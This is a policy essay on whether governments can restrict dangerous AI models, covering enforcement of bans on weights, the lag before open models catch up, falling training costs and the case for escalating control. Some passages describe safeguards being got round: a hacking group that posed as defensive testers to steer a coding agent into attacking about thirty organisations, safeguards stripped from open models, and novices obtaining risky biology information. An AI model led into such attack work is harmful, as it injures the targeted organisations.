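Cloud firms know less than banks about what their customers are doing. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to report foreign customers who train large models, but the rule never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A rule about running models would be harder to apply, because any AI start-up might rent the 32 H100 chips that can run Kimi K3, and the cloud firm may not be able to see which model a customer has loaded. Its reports would mostly concern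 innocent customers, as many bank reports do.

A bipartisan bill in the US House would give the government emergency powers over AI companies. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would require covered companies to be able to shut a model down fully and cut off its users. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. These powers are at the lower levels of coercion because they would not reach a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

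### Searches, surveillance and stings

Britain's border force has tested software that checks phones and laptops against a Home Office database of millions of abuse images found in past police investigations. The check takes about 15 seconds and doesn't download the device's contents, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. In trials, officers examined 44 devices whose owners had consented, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. Under the Act, officers can require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds such material. Refusing without reasonable cause is an offence.

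A similar scan for listed weights seems technically possible. The border software misses any image that is not in the database, and a weights scanner that relied on hashes would likewise miss any model that someone had altered. A scan for weights would probably also produce useful intelligence less often than the border searches did, because the officers were looking for people who might endanger children, while a scan for weights would also pick up engineers and students.

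Internet providers could look for downloads of model weights. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. A provider would notice that much traffic, but encryption would hide whether it was a model or a backup of someone's videos. Downloading a small model would not stand out. People could also share weights on hard drives, which internet surveillance would not detect.

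Undercover work might work better against sellers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online, discovered an anonymous web page linking to models adapted to produce images of 128 named victims. Investigators can pose as buyers of such models, and could do the same with anyone selling a general-purpose model modified for attacks. Stings against people who merely want a banned model would be harder to justify. An officer offering free weights on a programming forum would attract many curious people and perhaps no one who planned an attack. To identify dangerous people, a sting would have to test what they meant to do with the model, as terrorism stings do.

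### Drugs, abuse images, nuclear material and encryption

Governments have tried to restrict many other things that people can hide, copy or make. Four of these efforts had widely different outcomes.

| Regime | What it targets | How easily authorities detect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drugs | Substances, and the people who make, sell and use them | Moderately: searches and tests work, but shipments are small | Roughly 300 million people a year still use illegal drugs |
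| Child sexual abuse material | Images, videos and the people who share them | Easily for known files, poorly for new ones | Many arrests and removals, but supply continues |
| Nuclear material | Uranium and plutonium fit for weapons, and the plants that make them | Fairly easily: the material is scarce and the plants are large | Nine states have nuclear weapons; no terrorist group is known to have built one |
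| Encryption in the 1990s | Exports of strong encryption software from the United States | Poorly after publication | The software spread, and the government gave up most of the controls |

A ban on AI models would be harder to enforce than a ban on drugs in one respect, because a person needs to copy a model only once. Drug users run out and have to buy again, and each purchase gives the police another chance to catch someone. Production would be easier to police, though, because very few organisations can train a leading model, whereas drug gangs can make their product in a field or a shed. Demand for a banned model might also be weaker than demand for an addictive drug, since most people could use a legal model for the same work.

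Abuse images are more like model weights, because both are files that people can copy without limit. Enforcement has not made the images scarce. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports as containing or linking to such material in 2025, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. That was 7% more than the year before, though better detection may explain some of the rise. But hospitals, universities and thousands of firms have good reasons to keep open-weight models, while almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep abuse images. Companies therefore search for the images willingly, and courts rarely have to consider an innocent purpose.

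Nuclear controls work partly because inspectors can weigh nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if a plant loses that much, its records will show a shortfall. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, and every copy works as well as the original. Advanced chips are much more like uranium, so the nuclear comparison supports controls on chips better than controls on weights.

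Opponents of restrictions might prefer a comparison with encryption. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated the release of PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. According to a post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, the government spent years trying to keep such software inside the country and "ultimately, it lost". Competitors rebuilt the technology from published research, and its economic value made the controls hard to sustain. The post is sponsored content from the training company QA, but the main facts are well known.

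This history is strong evidence against relying on export controls once software is public. It is weaker evidence against a ban on possession, because the United States never banned its own citizens from having strong encryption. PGP also ran on any home computer, whereas the largest open-weight models need dozens of expensive chips. That difference matters less for small models, and will matter less for large ones as chips improve.

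### Three hard cases

Suppose a student lawfully downloads a model, the government bans it a month later, and the student keeps the copy. A possession law can cover this without punishing the original download, because keeping the file after the ban takes effect is a new choice. A fair law would give people notice and time to delete their copies.

The student might have a defence, depending on which existing offence the legislature imitated. If it copied section 58, a student who was studying the model could cite academic research. The offence for image-generators protects people who received the file without asking for it and deleted it within a reasonable time, or who had no reason to suspect what it was. Neither defence would cover this student, who asked for the model and knows what it is. Prosecutors might still decline to bring the case, but many people would be relying on their discretion.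 The police would also be unlikely to find the drive unless they were searching the student's home for another reason.

A hospital that runs a banned model offline is much easier to find. It has managers, lawyers and insurers, and would probably comply once a regulator wrote to it. If the legislature copied the British image-generator offence, managers who knowingly let the hospital keep the model could face prosecution along with the hospital. So the ban would work best against one of the users least likely to misuse the model, and the hospital might have to replace a tool that its staff had tested and that kept patient data in the building.

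Drug law allows hospitals to hold morphine if they lock it away and record each dose. A government could license hospitals to keep a banned model under similar conditions. However, checking the register against the stock can reveal that morphine is missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original file in place. A licence would therefore need to require security against theft, such as keeping the weights on machines that no single employee can copy from. If hundreds of hospitals obtained licences, the model could leak from any of them.

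In the third case, attackers use only permitted models. Suppose a government bans models able to break into a company network on their own, but permits weaker ones. A group uses one permitted model to find flaws and another to write code, with a simple program passing work between them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group did something similar in 2025 with a single commercial model. The group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent, told the model it was doing defensive testing, and used it to target about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The tools were mostly open source and unsophisticated, but the way the group combined and scaled them was new.

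Repeated attempts can also take a permitted model past a threshold. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. If that rate held and the attempts were independent, a group that tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. But a real company might notice the failed attempts, and repetition does not help with a task the model cannot do. In a test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20.

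A ban on particular weights would not catch this group, because every file it holds is legal. The police would have to prove what its members intended, which hacking and terrorism laws already allow. Investigators would need to learn about the plan in time to stop it, and informants and intercepted messages could help. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the model ran through its own service, but no developer would be watching a group that used only open-weight models on its own machines.

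### What a ban on published weights could reach

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is more confident. MacCarthy calls a blanket ban on open models "a terrible idea" and wants to ban only those that fail a mandatory safety assessment. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly argues for letting any model that passes onto the US market. MacCarthy answers the objection that only law-abiding people would obey by arguing that governments ban guns despite the same objection, with great benefit to public safety. Users would still have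 to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. Dangerous models would end up on the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would not want to look.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary companies. A firm like Airbnb would not risk prosecution to keep a banned model in its customer service software. The argument is weaker for anyone who already has a copy of the model and can run it on private hardware. MacCarthy also concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore servers, companies and customers. People planning serious crimes are the most likely to use these gaps, so a ban could stop most of a model's users but few of the people it was aimed at.

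The safety assessment is also difficult because, as MacCarthy acknowledges, people can strip the safeguards from some open models in minutes. If assessors test a model with its safeguards on, it may pass even though criminals will use a version without them. Removing the safeguards before testing would tell assessors more about the danger, but many useful models may then fail.

When a model is assessed may matter more than how strictly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The British and American testers published their findings on its hacking ability on 23 July. The two governments had an assessment four days before anyone could download the model, but they had no authority to stop a Chinese company from releasing it.

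China does have that authority. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. MacCarthy also sees cooperation with China as the answer to the offshore problem, and notes that the two countries already work together against child pornography networks and cyber scam centres. If Beijing blocked a dangerous model before release, other governments would not have to search for copies unless the weights leaked or another developer published an equivalent model.

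## Why a restriction on a model weakens over time

After a government restricts a leading model, an equivalent usually appears within months. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its availability to people no developer or government supervises. A restriction on the leading model alone cannot keep the capability from those people for longer than this lag.

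### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that scores about as well. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. The average was about three months by October 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for the first five months of 2026.

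Those recent averages describe general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks, but only one from the previous November on the networks. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed by 6 to 7 months on Epoch's hacking index. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has started to grow again.

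Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or on material that resembles them. If so, the longer lag is probably closer to what users would notice.

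An average is also a poor guide to sudden jumps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open-weight models will match them. In July, Kimi K3 still could not produce the most serious kind of browser exploit. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. That task is probably easier, because a published fix shows where the flaw is.

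All these estimates are measured from the day a closed model is released. If its developer had already been using it internally for some months, defenders within the company had longer to prepare than the estimates imply, and thieves had longer to try to steal it.

### Rivals, distillation, publication and theft

The first developer to match a leading closed model is often another closed developer. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. Just after the June order against Anthropic, the security researcher Bruce Schneier told WIRED that other models would match Mythos and Fable within months, and that open models would do so slightly later (*‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said in April that the world should prepare for these capabilities to be widely available in "6,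 12, 24 months."

Distillation can speed up a rival's work. A developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers skips much of the computing the stronger model needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and used 3% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Distillation works best for catching up, since it gives a developer no direct way to surpass the model being copied.

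People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. But Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if Washington blamed distillation. If Ball and Lambert are right, shutting foreign customers out of closed models would slow Chinese developers less than US officials hope.

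Publishing a model's weights ends the lag for everyone who has enough chips to run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside testers found that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

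If someone steals the model's weights, the lag ends for whoever gets the copy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. If the thief kept the weights secret, the government might also go on believing that its restriction still held.

### The arithmetic of cheaper training

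A group that has no copy of a model can train its own once training is cheap enough. Suppose that the leading developer used *G* times as much computing power as the group can afford, and that the amount needed for the same capability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the group needs 1/*g*ᵗ of the original amount. It can afford this once *g*ᵗ = *G*, so the gap closes in

*t* = ln *G* / ln *g* years.

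| Gap (*G*) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

A developer that trains on 100,000 chips uses 1,000 times as much compute as a group that trains on 100 of the same chips for the same length of time. A gap in money closes sooner than a gap in compute because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that improvement at about 1.3 times a year. With *g* = 3, the combined factor is 3.9, so a thousandfold gap in money closes in 5.1 years instead of 6.3.

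Any licence requirement that applies only to large training runs weakens for the same reason. At *g* = 3, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were enough, governments could probably no longer control training by tracking chips.

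### Why estimates of *g* differ so much

The best-known estimate is that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 3 each year. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues derived it from language models released between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at about 3 by tracking the falling price of using open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

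The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. For each level of ability, Scher identified the models that reached it with less computing power than any earlier model, and measured how fast the requirement fell. The weighted average of the results was 60× per year, but the median was 16×. Scher expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

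*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with results from 2 to 400 and a median of about 10. It calls the method "quite unreliable".

Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that were a monthly trend, *g* would be 5¹², or about 244 million. Critics of Scher's estimate object that inefficiently trained models like Grok inflate it. A reply in the post's discussion points out that the figures are still 16 to 26 at levels of ability where no such model appears.

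Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, also distorts estimates of the computing power needed, because researchers normally leave out what went into the stronger model. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scores 150 on a general index and Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148. Kimi K2.5 needed about an eleventh of the computing power, although Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, trained it partly on other models' answers, a group without access to those answers could not have reached a similar score with so little computing power.

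New methods may also help large developers more than small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, a formula with a single *g* underestimates how long a small group must wait. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

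Ho, who wrote both the Epoch article and the 2024 paper, now guesses that *g* is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Across that range, a thousandfold gap would take between 1.8 and 10 years to close. AI systems that do AI research could raise *g* further, though Ho suspects that a shortage of computing power for training would hold them back. A government that relies on the high cost of training should probably plan for about three years, and be ready for the cost to fall sooner.

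### Cheaper running

Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, by a factor of 75 a year, and slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. Part of the fall may therefore reflect lower profit margins, and they warn against reading the numbers as exact.

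These prices include closed services that a government can supervise. How soon a model fits on hardware that nobody checks matters more for restrictions. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on one consumer chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. Kimi K3 is far too large for such a chip, but a smaller model that matches it may fit. If the pattern holds, someone who has to rent 32 chips from a cloud firm today could do similar work at home next year without leaving a customer record.

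Cheap models also let an attacker try more often. At advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though it didn't get as far into the network.

### The leaders also move ahead

Efficiency gains help the leading developers as well. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. When a small company can afford the performance the leader had two years ago, the leader usually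 has a better model.

Some writers find this reassuring. An essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they look, because leading models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

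That argument is good when the concern is market share, because a company has to stay ahead of its competitors, but it is much weaker when the concern is safety. A government that restricts a model usually fears a specific capability, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and that capability does not become harmless when a better model appears. The better model helps only if someone uses it to fix the hospital's network before an attacker gets in. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

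The time gained by restricting a model may be less useful in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues think that leading models could find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, but that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model. A leading model's advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and other models catch up.

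### What slows diffusion

A few organisations hold the largest stocks of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre by that measure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. By the formula, a training run that fills Colossus 2 today would fit in Horinger after 14 months at *g* = 10, or after nearly two and a half years at *g* = 3. Chip controls therefore delay a rival of this size, but probably not for long.

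Rising budgets at the frontier do more to keep new capabilities from small groups. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing, for both training and running models, grows fourfold each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If training budgets at the frontier also grow fourfold each year while a small group's budget stays the same, the gap is four times as wide for each year's new capabilities as for the previous year's. The group then waits 7 months longer for them at *g* = 10, or 15 months longer at *g* = 3. This protection disappears if a large developer publishes its weights. It also does little to keep specialised models from small groups if those models never needed much computing. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of OpenAI's GPT-3.

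Misuse often takes skills or equipment that a model does not supply. Uren describes Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 intrusions. Its key members were unusually good at talking IT support staff into letting them in. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-run company. For a biological weapon, someone would still need a laboratory, materials and practical experience. These obstacles don't depend on how widely a model has spread, though better models may reduce some of them.

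Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which might delay the spread of a capability even when they publish the weights. In some experiments that Casper and colleagues review, this filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one method took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

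Filtering training data may work better for biology, where a developer can leave out a whole field without ruining the model for most customers. Users with enough suitable data could still probably train some of the missing knowledge back into a published model.

### Which restrictions fail, and how soon

| What happens | What stops working | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer in the same country matches the model | A request or order to one company | Weeks to months |
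| A foreign developer publishes comparable weights | Requests, orders and licences, unless that developer's government also acts | About 4 to 10 months on average |
| A foreign developer distils the model | Orders and licences that protect the weights but leave the model open to foreign customers | Probably months |
| Someone steals the weights | Requests, orders and licences, for the thief and anyone the thief supplies | At any time |
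| A comparable model runs on one consumer chip | Customer checks by cloud firms | About a year for general ability |
| A thousandfold gap in training power closes | Licences that cover only large training runs | 1.7 to 6.3 years, for *g* from 60 down to 3 |

How long a restriction stays effective also depends on which capability the government is worried about. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Forty-eight days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with it. If the Commerce Department had kept its June order against Anthropic in force, the order would by then have made little difference to a foreign company that wanted help with ordinary office work. But the government was worried about hacking. The best closed models could still exploit browser flaws in ways that Kimi K3 could not, so the order could have continued to have some effect on hacking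 for months.

A government can address some of these failures without going above the third level. If a second American company matches the restricted model, a licence rule can cover both. If training gets cheaper, regulators can lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more firms. But once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model, even if a domestic licence keeps it out of American products.

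Penalties for possession would still apply once a model comparable to the restricted one can run on a desktop computer, but they would be harder to enforce because no cloud firm could tell the police who was using it. People disagree about whether a government would then have to penalize possession.

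## The argument that governments will have to escalate

Some people expect governments to penalize possession of dangerous AI models, and eventually to police holders and users as they now police suspected terrorists. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Some AI models will let small groups cause mass harm.
2. These models will reach people whom no developer or government supervises.
3. Defences will not improve fast enough to keep the harm tolerable.
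4. No government will tolerate the result.
5. Only preventive policing of the people who hold and use the models would then work.

These five premises support a prediction that governments will escalate, but they don't show that governments should. Someone could accept all five and still think that the policing would be worse than the attacks. To justify escalation, the argument would need a different fourth premise, a judgement that the harm prevented outweighs the burdens of enforcement. The prediction could come true even if the first three premises are false, because governments act on what they believe about a danger.

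The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), set out the general case for preventive policing. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), forecast how the US government would take control of AI. Together they cover most of the argument, though neither defends all of it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can un-invent a technology once it has been drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

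Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail, because other scientists would rediscover the method. A government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Before long someone would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what happened. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the state survives by raiding homes, paying informants, monitoring everyone's devices and perhaps executing people on the spot for possessing the materials.

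The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

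Whether a technology is this dangerous depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could spend that year making a sufficiently deadly pathogen, a single success would kill billions.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack and could not be deterred. That is more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If each of them could destroy a city, about 80 cities would be destroyed even if police stopped 99% of the attackers. So he imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

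Bostrom does not recommend building this system and gives no overall verdict on it. He warns that it could protect a despotic regime from rebellion. He treats the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

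### Leicht's forecast

Leicht starts from the state's monopoly on violence. Early nation states disarmed warlords and private armies, and later ones took control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He expects governments to treat AI the same way. He argues that if powerful models spread to everyone, criminals and careless developers will do far more damage than anyone has yet, and that "Government simply will not tolerate this future."

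He describes control growing step by step, as officials raise risks that companies cannot rule out. If a developer publishes the weights, someone might train away the safeguards. If it sells access, a rival might distil the model, a customer might find a jailbreak, or a thief might get into the data centre. An honest company can only say that an attack would take time or would probably fail, and that will not satisfy an official whose job is to prevent disasters. Each new worry leads to a restriction that starts out too broad and is narrowed after protests, but part of it stays. In the end, hosts, developers and exporters of weights all need permission, which officials often refuse.

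The June order against Anthropic fits this pattern well. The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days, but the company's new security commitments remained. Open-weight models fit less well so far, because the US government has not restricted them in the four months since Leicht wrote. However, he expected officials to begin with stricter procurement rules, quiet pressure on hosting companies and general talk of risk rather than a quick ban.

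Leicht also explains why AI may be easier to lock down than encryption was in the 1990s. Encryption was too elusive for any government to control, but leading AI developers depend on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. The government also needs them, for strategic advantage and for the stock market. A state could also use its own AI to keep control by monitoring chips, watching for developers who are catching up, and widening its lead over them.

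This argument is persuasive for training a leading model, but much less so for a model that someone has already published, because the copies no longer depend on the developer, its investors or its data centres. In that respect, published weights are more like encryption software than Leicht's comparison suggests.

His forecast also does not go as far as the argument's conclusion. He describes control over companies, up to turning a private developer into something like a government body, but not prison for private people who keep a file. He also does not welcome what he predicts. He would accept "a good deal more dangerous misuse" in return for wider access to the best models, and his proposals aim to spread the government's new powers among more institutions.

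The programmer Steve Yegge goes further, predicting that governments, each acting on its own, will control AI like nuclear weapons within two or three generations of models (quoted in Pesce 2026, *Turing Police*). His prediction also relies on control of the supply chain, so it has the same difficulty with weights that are already public.

### Help for attackers in biology

The argument most needs evidence about biology, because one small group could cause a global disaster with a pathogen. Models overtook most experts on written tests some time ago. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

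Novices can draw on some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

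The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

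So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices some help, but not the fourfold improvement that Zhang found on computer tasks.

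The usual explanation is that laboratory work takes practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that an untrained person often lacks skill rather than knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that this view groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They say a novice can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

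Bad advice was another reason for the weak result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other participants, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

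Other recent evidence supports this. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many tests are now too easy to be informative, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. Trained people may benefit more than novices. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than before.

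None of this shows that a model has enabled a mass-casualty attack. Quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Models already supply much of the knowledge an attacker would need, but it is still unknown whether they can help a small group complete the practical work.

### Help for attackers in hacking

There are real cases of AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. The company judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

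Except in one case of distillation, the attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, not Fable or Mythos. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and can see only what happens on its own services, so the report cannot show how common such attacks are. It does show that relatively unskilled people can now do what used to take a team. The damage was theft, extortion and spying, which is serious but far below what Bostrom has in mind. An attack that shut down hospitals or power grids across a country would come closer, but the report describes none.

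Some observers think people exaggerated the danger of the strongest models. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites a test by the security expert Stanislav Fort. All eight of the cheap open-weight models Fort tried could find a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a success for Mythos. But Fort already knew the flaw was there, and the test is weak evidence of how well those models would find unknown flaws or exploit the ones they found. The result is also only partly reassuring, because it means some of the ability officials wanted to restrict was already public.

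### Reaching people nobody supervises

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about 4 to 10 months, which is good evidence for the second premise. The best objection is that this lag is for general ability and may be different for one dangerous skill.

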